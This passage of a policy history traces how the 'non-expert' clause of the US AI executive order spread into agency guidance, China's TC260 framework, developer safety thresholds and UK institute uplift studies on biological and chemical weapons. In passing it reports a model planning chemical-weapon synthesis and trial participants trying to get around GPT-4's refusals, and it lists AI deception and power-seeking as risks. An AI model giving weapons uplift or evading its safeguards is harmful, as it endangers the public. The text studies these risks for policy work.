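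The phrase in section 4.2 seems to come almost entirely from the commitments. It uses the usual "barrier to entry", and the topics after it include the use of tools and self-replication, which the seven companies had also agreed in July to test for. The order has "barrier of entry" a few pages earlier, which suggests that different people wrote the two passages, or at least that the passages were based on different texts.

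The changes help trace later copies. A text that describes non-experts who "acquire" or "use" weapons, or that applies "synthesize" to nuclear weapons, probably derives from the order, because someone working from the white paper alone would have had no reason to write either.

### Could the resemblance have another cause?

The researchers seem unlikely to have copied their list from the order when they revised the white paper, though they could have borrowed a few words. They would have had to cut a list covering all four types of weapon and four stages to two types and two stages, then add an example about disinformation with its own footnote. The list also fits the rest of the paper, whose introduction gives biochemical weapons, disinformation and evading human control as its examples, in that sequence.

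Another possibility is that one person contributed to both texts. The white paper has 24 authors and thanks 35 more people for feedback, and some contributors had attended a workshop on a draft. Any of them could have sent the list to an official or advised on the definition, without the drafters needing to read the published paper. This would make little difference to whether governments led, because the wording would still have started with researchers and company staff before reaching the government.

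Borrowing from the white paper, or from people close to it, remains the most likely explanation, though both lists might also derive from an older text. Anderljung and colleagues were careful about credit. They cited a source for the "broad data" definition and footnoted every example on their list, but they did not credit anyone else for the list's wording in those footnotes.

The evidence for the non-expert example was thinner than its later use might suggest. The footnote cites two experiments, both run by specialists. In one, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it proposed more than 40,000. In the other, researchers connected a language model to an automated laboratory and found that the model would sometimes plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The experiments showed that AI could do some of the chemistry, which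 is a reason to worry about novices, but neither tested novices using these systems.

### What RAND contributed

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported for Politico that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that does much of its research for the US government, had played a key part in writing the order. Politico also reported that Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, and others there supplied "substantial" written drafts and were especially involved in section 4. Senator Ted Cruz raised the report in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Matheny had acknowledged a few days before the signing that RAND had helped draft the order.

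RAND described a more modest role. Cruz paraphrases its spokesperson as saying that RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes the spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, as saying that RAND's job was to do research and share it "with policymakers". The article also claims that RAND's work included drafting "the final documents", which goes further than Cruz's summary of Politico. That claim deserves little weight, because DailyAI cites only the Politico story and giving drafts to officials is not the same as writing the final text.

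Cruz is also a hostile source. In his letter he accuses RAND of helping the administration censor social media and treats the order as a continuation of that effort. But his main evidence about the drafting is easy to check. He wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's Senate testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023). Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, the day Anthropic published its first policy and about six weeks before the order.

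Some of the six proposals are certainly in the order. Alstott wanted owners of large computing clusters to report them, and section 4.2 requires this, though it sets the threshold by computing speed and he had suggested a number of chips. He also proposed 10^26 operations as the threshold for security rules on frontier models, and the order uses the same number. The match is striking but doesn't prove that the figure came from him. Alstott described it as several times larger than for any system yet made, and anyone else looking for a round number just above the existing models could have chosen it.

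On other points the order is much weaker than Alstott's advice. He wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, with unsafe models held back until developers fixed them. Section 4.2 only requires companies to report their own test results. He also wanted to require screening of all synthetic genetic material above a certain length, while the order directs officials to set up a framework that encourages screening and ties it to federal research funding. "All six" overstates the overlap if it means more than six topics in common.

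None of this is evidence about the non-expert clause, which is in section 3. The reporting about RAND concerns section 4, and Alstott's testimony does not contain the word "non-expert". He warned that AI could already help "nonstate actors" with biological attacks and would keep reducing "the barriers to launch such attacks" until a lone person could cause a pandemic. That is close to the phrase in section 4.2, which also concerns non-state actors, barriers and biology. If RAND influenced the order's language about weapons, it probably did so there.

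It seems likely that the definition of dual-use foundation models came from a different draft than section 4's reporting rules, or that RAND or an official pasted in the white paper's list. If RAND had proposed the definition along with the rules, one would expect more consistent language, but the order has two kinds of user and two prepositions. RAND may still have proposed both, because the definition exists mainly for section 4 to use, and anyone drafting a duty to report these models would want to define the term.

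Documents released since then do not settle the matter. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on papers obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, who worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to help with AI policy, while the university kept paying his salary and was reimbursed by the government. The papers are about hiring, and Matheny had left more than a year before the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

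Critics have also pointed to RAND's funding. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. This was one of two grants that made up the $16 million Cruz mentioned. Cruz added that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. These ties help explain why RAND worked on catastrophic risks from AI and why officials heard from people with similar concerns, but not why the order used the word "non-experts", which neither Anthropic's first policy nor Alstott had used.

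### Reuse in Washington

Section 4.4 of the order, which covers CBRN threats, does not mention non-experts. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security to evaluate within 180 days how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, and to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. It also commissioned a biosecurity study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. In its spring 2024 report, the Department of Homeland Security warned of lower barriers for actors at every level of sophistication but did not single out novices.

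Later documents repeated the clause mostly where agencies needed the legal definition. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report on dual-use foundation models with publicly available weights, and NIST issued draft guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models. Both documents used the order's term and repeated its definition, including the non-expert clause. The Commerce Department did the same that September when it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which kept 10^26 operations as the reporting threshold.

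When officials described the danger in their own words, they tended to leave out the non-expert. NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, also from July 2024, describes easier access to dangerous information and design capabilities without specifying who gains it. The national security memorandum of October 2024 directed the government's AI Safety Institute to test whether models could speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, which would include speeding it up for professionals. So agencies largely repeated the order's non-expert wording by quoting it, and there is little sign that officials had adopted a novice test as their own measure of the risk.

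Members of Congress followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter from April, Jack Reed, Mitt Romney and two other senators warned about extreme risks from AI. They mentioned the order's "focus" on CBRN and cyber risks, but to describe whom AI might help, they cited a British government report that predicted lower barriers to entry for "less sophisticated threat actors". They also quoted a warning about a would-be terrorist, in effect a novice, who does not know where to find instructions and tricks a public model into supplying them. Romney was the senior Republican on the subcommittee that had heard Alstott's testimony, so he had encountered the argument about barriers before the order was issued.

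### A close match in Beijing

The closest copy of the clause outside the US government is in China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024). TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity, published it on 9 September 2024 and supplied the English text itself. One entry concerns the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies".

| | Executive order | TC260's English text |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Security, national economic security, public health or safety | National security, economic security, public health security |
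| What changes | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "Greatly reducing the capability requirements" |
| For whom | "Non-experts" | "Non-experts" |
| Stages | "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "Design, synthesize, acquire, and use" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Nuclear, biological, chemical, and missiles |
| Cyber | Automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, "a wide range of potential targets" | Automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, "a wide range of potential targets" |

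TC260's wording is too close to the order's to be a coincidence. The four verbs come in the same sequence, the cyber example follows the weapons example as it does in the order, and both examples illustrate the same three kinds of harm. TC260 also kept "synthesize" when it added missiles to the list, though the verb suits missiles even less than the weapons already listed.

TC260's wording came from the order or from something that reproduced it. It did not come from the white paper, whose example lacks the words "acquire" and "use" and does not mention nuclear weapons. The NTIA and NIST documents had included the definition a few weeks earlier, so TC260's staff could have found it in any of several places. The English text has "capability requirements" where the order has "barrier", as might happen if the American clause had been translated into Chinese and later back into English.

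TC260 replaced the American list of weapons with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. This was evidently the committee's usual list, since it appears in two other places, where TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data about these weapons out of training and to trace how customers use AI systems. The entry omits the order's third example, evading human control by deception. TC260 covers loss of control under ethics, in different language that refers to AI copying itself and seeking power.

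TC260's term "capability requirements" is also more specific than the order's "barrier", which a model could lower by saving a non-expert money. To reduce the capability a person needs, a model has to make up for missing skill, or at least missing means of some kind. TC260's wording is therefore a little closer to companies' current novice thresholds, though it still has no baseline and no definition of a non-expert.

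As in the order, the words did not trigger any safeguards. They describe a risk in a document that Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* calls non-binding guidance. The committee does not credit the United States, and presents the framework as a way to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023, the same month as Biden's order.

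The Chinese wording has since changed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), version 2.0 of the framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth and warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Its concern is extremists and terrorists, who may or may not have training.

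## The first developer tiers after the order, December 2023 to October 2024

OpenAI published the first safety framework with a novice tier on 18 December 2023, seven weeks after President Biden signed the order. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that October Anthropic added a novice tier to the policy it had adopted a year earlier. All three companies tied skill to a level of education, which the order had not done. None described the threshold as a "barrier of entry" or named the order when explaining where its tier came from.

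### OpenAI's four levels

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI set out four risk levels for CBRN threats and described most of them by who could do what with the model's help.

| Level | Experts | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No more useful than textbooks or search engines | The same |
| Medium | Get meaningful help to create a known threat | Not mentioned |
| High | Can develop a novel threat | People with basic training can create a threat |
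| Critical | Can develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Anyone can create a known threat |

A model would also be Critical if it could carry out the whole process itself once somebody connected it to the right equipment.

OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards kept its risk at Medium or below, and would continue developing one only if they kept its risk at High or below. Helping novices counted as High, the third of four levels and the lowest at which OpenAI would hold a model back. A model that gave trained specialists meaningful help with a known weapon would be Medium, and OpenAI could release it without adding safeguards.

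OpenAI tolerated this because experts already have "significant domain expertise and reputation", which presumably meant that they need the help less and have more to lose. That may be right, but it depends on numbers OpenAI did not give. In the earlier two-stage attack, a novice had a 0.1 percent chance of success overall. Suppose an expert has a 90 percent chance at one stage and a 20 percent chance at the other, or 18 percent overall. If a model doubles everyone's chance at the harder stage, the expert gains 18 percentage points and the novice gains a tenth of a point, so one hostile expert adds as much risk as 180 hostile novices. Releasing Medium models is reasonable if hostile experts are very rare, or if the model seldom helps them with anything they find hard.

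Read literally, the High threshold for novices is demanding. The model must enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a CBRN threat, and OpenAI's example of basic training is an introductory undergraduate biology course. A model that enabled only the best students to create a threat would not qualify. The order's definition is much easier to meet, because a model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts even if all of them still failed.

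OpenAI's threshold also covers fewer stages than the order. Its only verb is "create", so helping a novice buy or steal a finished weapon would not count, whereas the order includes "acquire". The Medium and Critical levels refer to a "known" threat, but the High entry for novices refers only to "a CBRN threat". OpenAI may have left out a word. The baseline is textbooks and search engines, with no date given.

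The order counts both the student with one biology course and the person with no training as "non-experts." OpenAI put them on different levels because a model that helps the student cannot be released, while one that helps the untrained person cannot be released or developed further.

OpenAI called the levels speculative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found it vague in several places and thought its Critical thresholds were too high. In his summary, he objected to only one of the High thresholds, the one for autonomy.

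### Google DeepMind's amateurs and experts

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included two thresholds, or "Critical Capability Levels", for biology. A model reaches the amateur level if it can significantly enable "a non-expert to develop known biothreats" that increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means". It reaches the expert level if it can significantly enable an expert, "i.e. PhD or above", to develop novel biothreats that could lead to a very severe incident.

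Both levels are numbered 1, and neither outranks the other. Google DeepMind had drawn up five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for released models, but had not yet decided which of these each capability level would require. In the meantime, the company would prepare a response plan for any model that came close to the amateur level. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause deployment or development, or add further checks to make sure the model did not reach that level without them. It aimed to have all this working by early 2025.

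Google DeepMind defined "expert" but not "non-expert". If a non-expert is anyone who is not an expert, a technician with a master's degree in virology and fifteen years in a laboratory counts as one. The company's reasons suggest that it meant a smaller group. It wrote that many biothreats are out of non-experts' reach because they don't know which agents are harmful or how to obtain and misuse them, but such a technician would already know a good deal of this.

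Google DeepMind was considering chemical, radiological and nuclear risks for a later version, though it was already testing its models for them. The order had listed all four types of weapon six months earlier, so if the company was working from that list, it kept only biological weapons. The company described the risk as models assisting the "development, preparation and/or execution" of a biological attack, but both thresholds mention only "develop".

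Google DeepMind's pairing of novices with known threats and experts with novel ones resembles OpenAI's High level, which a model reaches either by helping an expert with something novel or by helping someone with basic training. Google DeepMind seems to have split that level in two and specified that the novice's threat is a known one. The pairing does not come from the order, which makes no such distinction, or from the July white paper, in which a non-expert designs and synthesizes new weapons. In a footnote on the approach it was following, Google cited OpenAI's preparedness page, Anthropic's policy, a METR post and a UK government paper. Two companies might pair skill and novelty this way independently, since beginners are more likely to copy than invent, but the citation makes that assumption unnecessary.

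The word "non-expert" also has a likely source inside Google DeepMind. The company thanked Joslyn Barnhart, second author of the July white paper that contains the non-expert example, and Toby Shevlane, lead author of the May 2023 paper on testing for extreme risks. Seb Farquhar, another author of the May paper, helped develop the framework. All three had been writing about these abilities since before the order.

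The company credited only one government, the British, whose term "responsible capability scaling" it used for the whole approach. That is good evidence that UK guidance helped shape the framework's structure, but the term describes a process and has nothing to do with novices. At the framework's launch, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) gave the general reason that future breakthroughs may bring risks beyond those of present models.

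### Anthropic's science graduate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, replaced the broad misuse test in the 2023 policy with a threshold for CBRN weapons that depends on the attacker's education. Anthropic stated the threshold twice in the policy and again in a post published the same day, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

| Where | How much help | To whom | To do what |
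|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, summary | "Significantly help" | People with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" | "Create/obtain and deploy" |
| Policy, appendix | "Significantly assist" | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | "Obtaining, producing, or deploying" |
| Launch post | "Meaningfully assist" | "Someone with a basic technical background" | "Creating or deploying" |

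Anthropic referred readers to the appendix for the thresholds "in full", so the appendix's "or" presumably governs rather than the summary's "and". Nobody seems to have checked the three wordings against each other as a lawyer would, and the variation suggests that Anthropic's staff thought of the threshold as an idea they could paraphrase.

The appendix's assumption that attackers start with "no initial specialized expertise" does not quite fit the summary's example. A microbiology graduate has an undergraduate STEM degree but also some of the most relevant expertise. Anthropic may have meant graduates in other fields.

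Anthropic said it fixed its baseline at the online resources of 2023 to see how much the current generations of models were adding, and it admitted that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Some of those models were already online in 2023. The 2023 policy had excluded rival companies' language models from the baseline. The new definition doesn't mention them, though including them would make it hard to measure what current models add.

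Anthropic's only CBRN threshold was its novice tier. It had no expert tier and had not yet defined anything higher. A model could reach ASL-3 under the 2023 policy by giving professionals a new method of attack, but under the 2024 threshold it would also have to help people with basic backgrounds. Anthropic's stated reason for the threshold was that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and the company saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

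So a model that only helped trained people make known weapons would not have triggered stronger safeguards at any of the three companies. OpenAI would have rated it Medium and could have released it. The other two companies had no threshold for that kind of help.

### What a developer needs from the word

"Non-expert" covers everyone from a schoolchild to a doctoral student, so a company testing a model against that term must choose whom to recruit. It could find that people who had never studied science made no progress, and release the model, when a test with people a few months short of a doctorate would have revealed a serious problem. "Basic training" and "undergraduate" narrow the choice, because a company can advertise for such people and check their transcripts.

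The beta's sample scorecard describes trials on professionals with doctorates and on undergraduates with some coursework in biology. Six weeks after releasing the beta, OpenAI published such a trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It recruited 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university-level biology course, almost exactly the division used in the framework's Medium and High levels. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The framework had left open whether its baseline included generative AI, and OpenAI settled this by disqualifying anyone in the internet-only group who used it.

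The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap between the two gains doesn't establish that models help experts more, because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

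OpenAI's entry requirement for students, "at least one course", was clear but had no upper limit, and people well above the minimum signed up. The students were more educated and experienced than expected, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

In the trial, OpenAI treated a score of eight out of ten as a cause for increased concern, but wrote that it did not yet know how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Two months later, OpenAI (2024) used firmer language in a comment to the NTIA, describing the study as having concluded that GPT-4 posed "no significant marginal risk". In the study itself, OpenAI had called the uplift mild and inconclusive, and warned against relying on statistical significance alone.

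Anthropic also needed a workable description of its novice because its policy put the burden of proof on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it and apply the ASL-3 safeguards. Showing that a model gives little help to science graduates is much easier than showing the same for every kind of non-expert.

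Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and that it kept a confidential list of particular CBRN abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The list was probably more useful to staff deciding whether to release a model than the public phrase about undergraduates.

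The order's definition did not have to serve any of these purposes, since nobody had to recruit a non-expert to apply it. Vagueness can even be useful in a law. If the order had specified people with one undergraduate biology course, a company could have argued that the definition did not cover a model that helped self-taught hobbyists. An agency or a court can decide such a case when it comes up, but a developer has to decide before release and wants two different teams to reach the same answer.

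Education is still only a proxy for ability. An introductory biology course may include little or no laboratory work, and a STEM degree may be in software engineering. OpenAI's example requires less study than Anthropic's but in a relevant subject, so a history graduate who once took introductory biology fits OpenAI's description but probably not Anthropic's. A physicist fits Anthropic's description, but fits OpenAI's only if physics counts as a "relevant" field, as it might for a nuclear weapon.

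### Looking for the order in the three texts

The table compares the novice thresholds with the order's clause, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it.

| | Executive order | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, amateur | Anthropic, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the help | "Non-experts" | "Anyone with basic training in a relevant field" | "A non-expert" | People with "basic technical backgrounds" |
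| How much help | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | "Significantly enabling" | "Significantly help" |
| Which weapons | CBRN | CBRN | Known biological threats | CBRN |
| Which stages | "Design, synthesize, acquire, or use" | "Create" | "Develop" | "Create/obtain and deploy" |
| Baseline | None | Textbooks and search engines | "Other means" | Online resources of 2023 |
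| What follows | The model fits a legal category | No release until safeguards reduce the risk | A response plan | ASL-3 safeguards |

No company copied the order's "substantially", its "barrier of entry" or its four verbs, "design, synthesize, acquire, or use". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) has "accessibility" where the order has "barrier". The mention of a CBRN threat's "engineering and/or synthesis cycle" in its Critical level doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed from the order. The order oddly applies "synthesize" to nuclear weapons, whereas OpenAI's "engineering" covers weapons that are not synthesized. OpenAI's "basic training" is closer to its own GPT-4 system card of March 2023, which refers to people without "formal scientific training", than to the order's wording.

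The timing also suggests that the order did not prompt OpenAI's framework. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, posted on 26 October 2023, four days before the signing, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team that would track CBRN threats among other risks. It also promised a policy with "a spectrum of protective actions". OpenAI had therefore already decided to write a framework and to cover weapons in it. But it had not yet published any levels, so the post does not show where the novice tier came from. OpenAI could have borrowed the idea from the order in the seven weeks between the signing and the framework's release, and it had known since July that an order was coming.

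If OpenAI did borrow one, it did not say so when it had the chance. Aleksander Mądry, who led the new team, described the framework to a Senate forum on 6 December, five weeks after the order was signed. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) presented it as a way of meeting the voluntary commitments of July and did not mention the order. In the beta, OpenAI also credited the July commitments and recognised other organisations for their responsible scaling policies. The July commitments gave OpenAI a reason to test for weapons risks, but they do not mention novices.

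The companies' comments to federal agencies show that they knew about the order. NIST lists comments from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on its tasks under the order, all dated 2 February 2024. In March, Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) answered the NTIA's questions about "dual-use foundation" models, the order's category, seven weeks before Google DeepMind published its thresholds. OpenAI's comment to the NTIA explains the company's four levels and cites the order only on screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

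OpenAI tried to influence the government with its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). It presented the Preparedness Framework as an existing commitment and recommended measuring AI's contribution to risk against "an appropriate baseline", with its own biology trial as the example. In effect, OpenAI was offering to fill a gap in the order's clause on non-experts. Its report on that trial cited the White House as one of several sources for the worry that AI could help people make biological threats, but not for the dividing line between experts and students.

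Anthropic's threshold is the strongest evidence for the order's influence. In September 2023 it did not specify the attacker's skill or list any stages. A year later it specified people without expertise, covered all four types of weapon, and listed "obtaining, producing, or deploying", close in meaning to the order's "acquire", "synthesize" and "use". Anthropic did not take obtaining or deploying from OpenAI's High level, which mentions neither. However, the July 2023 commitments, which Anthropic had signed and previously copied from, also cover acquiring and using weapons. Similar lists are common in arms control, and Anthropic's description of the attacker's education has no counterpart in the order.

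Anthropic wrote that it chose which capabilities to prioritise on the basis of commissioned research, experts, forecasters, public research, internal discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. Those conversations could plausibly have introduced Anthropic to the idea of defining novices by their education, which OpenAI had published ten months earlier. Criticism from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, may also have helped. In March 2024, its *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's first policy with UK government guidance and recommended that companies define verifiable risk thresholds.

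Anthropic wrote that the policy was in the spirit of "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US". This may not refer to the order, since Anthropic had already expressed the same sentiment in September 2023, before the order existed, and by October 2024 the order was nearly a year old and no longer a proposal. In the same passage, Anthropic named and linked the White House and Seoul commitments, which it said the policy helped to satisfy. In the launch post, it attributed the changes to a year's experience and to risk management in other high-consequence industries.

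The order had a clearer effect on who ran the tests. OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, agreed to study what AI models can do in bioscience, and the laboratory announced that the evaluations would support the order's tasks for the national laboratories. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protections than ASL-2. This promise resembles the order's reporting duty, although Anthropic did not connect the two. It is broader in one respect, because it covers any model that comes too close to the novice threshold, regardless of how much computing power went into it.

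## The UK institute's move from lowering barriers to measuring novices, 2023 to 2026

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In its papers for the summit, it warned about AI help to "less sophisticated" attackers, which isn't quite the same as help to non-experts. Ministers launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute first planned to test whether models lowered barriers for attackers in general. By December 2025 it was reporting how well people without a scientific background did with a model's help.

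OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published novice tiers by October 2024, so those results cannot have prompted the tiers. But British officials had other ways to influence companies. They asked for safety policies before the summit, suggested what the policies might contain, and tested models before release.

### A term from security assessments

The UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, published a few days before the order, predicted that AI would "almost certainly" keep lowering barriers to entry for "less sophisticated threat actors". The sentence probably came from an intelligence-style assessment. Almost the same sentence appears in the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which draws partly on intelligence assessments and includes a scale on which "almost certain" means a probability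 of at least 95 percent.

That confidence applied to attacks of every kind, including fraud and hacking. Officials were more cautious about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. They thought generative AI could assemble the relevant knowledge, but they expected other barriers to persist, such as the difficulty of acquiring components and the need for tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up by practice). They added that these barriers had been falling and that AI might make them fall faster. When four US senators cited the prediction in their April 2024 letter about extreme risks, they were therefore relying on a forecast that also covered ordinary crime.

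The summit papers' term "less sophisticated" can refer to skill, money, equipment or organisation, so it is hard to say whether a trained virologist working alone in a garage would count as sophisticated. *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, refers to "skilled and less skilled" attackers, which is closer to the idea of a novice.

Officials also wrote in the discussion paper that nobody could yet tell whether models gave people more capability than web search did, because studies had not controlled for web search. OpenAI's testers had put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines in March, but not in a controlled trial.

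Participants at Bletchley thought existing models had a small effect. According to the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the roundtables, GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks "slightly easier for less sophisticated bad actors", including attacks that involve designing biological or chemical weapons. Canada's industry minister chaired that discussion, and the UK published the summary as the summit's host, not as its own policy.

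### From a "human attacker" to a novice

The institute's founding document, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the task of finding out whether models could "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". The phrase "human attacker" covers both beginners and experts. It excludes AI systems acting on their own, which the document lists under loss of control.

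AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) now called human attackers "bad actors". The new term came no closer to setting a novice threshold, since a bad actor can have a doctorate. The institute also limited its first misuse tests to two areas: chemistry and biology, and cyberattacks.

But the word "novices" appears further down the same document, in a heading about what large language models might do for them. The evidence came from cyber security, where experts at the security firm Trail of Bits had divided a cyberattack into tasks before the summit and scored models on each against experts. They concluded that existing models might make a novice more capable or faster on a limited number of tasks. This was the experts' judgement, and they did not measure how people did without a model. The institute also warned that models were wrong so often that they might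 leave a novice worse off.

In the same period, the institute tested models dating from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions, with no user involved. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 60 percent.

The February document also described "human uplift evaluations", which would compare what bad actors could do with a model to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. OpenAI had published its biology trial, a controlled study that included near-novices, shortly before the institute announced that it wanted to run such evaluations.

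In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported that models answered more than 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. This also matters for novices because a model with expert knowledge has more to teach them. But the test could not show whether beginners would know what to ask or be able to follow the answers. Google DeepMind published its amateur threshold the same month, so companies were describing the danger in terms of novices while the institute's published biology results still compared models with experts.

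The institute published *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* on 24 October 2024, nine days after Anthropic's new policy took effect. It wrote that it compared models with experts or non-experts "depending on the risk model being assessed". If the worry was an inexperienced attacker, it advised testers to write prompts as such a person would, perhaps by copying them from recorded conversations, because a specialist's precise questions could draw out help that a beginner would never get. The institute had also begun to identify its own capability thresholds, but it still described one in terms of barriers, as capabilities that would "remove current barriers for malicious actors".

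AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes planned studies in which "less-sophisticated actors" would attempt cyber tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. AISI withheld the details of its dual-use science programme, which covers biology and chemistry, so the agenda doesn't show when the institute started testing novices in biology.

| Date | Field | Whose ability was in question | What the institute measured | Compared with |
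|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Cyber | A "novice" | Experts' judgement of how far models help | Expert performance |
| May 2024 | Chemistry and biology | No particular user | Models' answers to questions | People with PhD-level training |
| May 2025 (planned) | Cyber | "Less-sophisticated actors" | People's success at tasks | People with only the internet |
| December 2025 | Cyber | No particular user | Models' success at tasks graded from "novice" to expert | The experience a person would need |
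| December 2025 | Biology | "Non-experts" | Protocols that people wrote | People with only the internet |

The institute's cyber work used "novice" by February 2024 for someone the experts had in mind. The word entered its published biology results in December 2025, where it meant a person taking part in a study. By then, "novice" also meant the easiest of four levels of cyber task. A model that completes a novice-level task has done a beginner's work, which is different from helping a beginner do something harder.

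### The nearly fivefold figure

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* collects results from two years of testing, on models released up to October 2025. In one biology study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task called viral recovery. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing.

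The AI news site Transformer, in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, turned this into "almost five times more likely". That is only right if success is rare without a model, because odds are not probabilities. If p is the chance of success, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). Multiplying the odds by 4.7 gives a new chance of

p′ = 4.7p ÷ (1 + 3.7p)

The passage that reports the ratio does not give either group's success rate, so the table tries several.

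| Assumed chance with the internet only | Chance with a model | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 25% | 61% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Even the effect in the last row would be large. But "nearly five times the odds" could mean a change from almost nobody succeeding to a few people succeeding, or from half to most, and the security implications of these would be very different.

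Transformer also wrote that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory. The institute reported that it had checked selected protocols in a laboratory to validate its scoring, which is different from watching non-experts carry out what they had written.

The participants also had no scientific background, unlike the novices in OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Science graduates might gain more from a model than the participants did, because they can tell when it is wrong, or gain less, because they would do better without it. So the 4.7 figure cannot show whether a model has crossed either company's threshold.

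The institute's other biology tests mostly compared models with experts. On questions about troubleshooting experiments, human experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored almost 90 percent higher, or a little over 80 percent. Another test, on which models first beat experts in mid-2025, used photographs and questions that imitated how a novice would ask for help in a laboratory. This test represented novices only through the phrasing of its questions, much as the institute had recommended in October 2024.

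The institute also reported that in its internal studies, novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. (In a wet lab, people handle real samples and chemicals.) This is weaker evidence than the protocol study because the institute did not report alongside this result how novices without a model had done. The link between use and success may also just mean that persistent people both use the model more and succeed more often.

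### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The two results are compatible because the participants did different tasks. A model can write most of a protocol, so the person only has to ask for it and perhaps check it. In the laboratory, people have to do the work by hand and notice when something has gone wrong, and a model can help with this only if they describe the problem well. As in Anterola and colleagues' chain of stages, a large improvement in planning may not raise the overall chance of success much if most people fail at a later stage.

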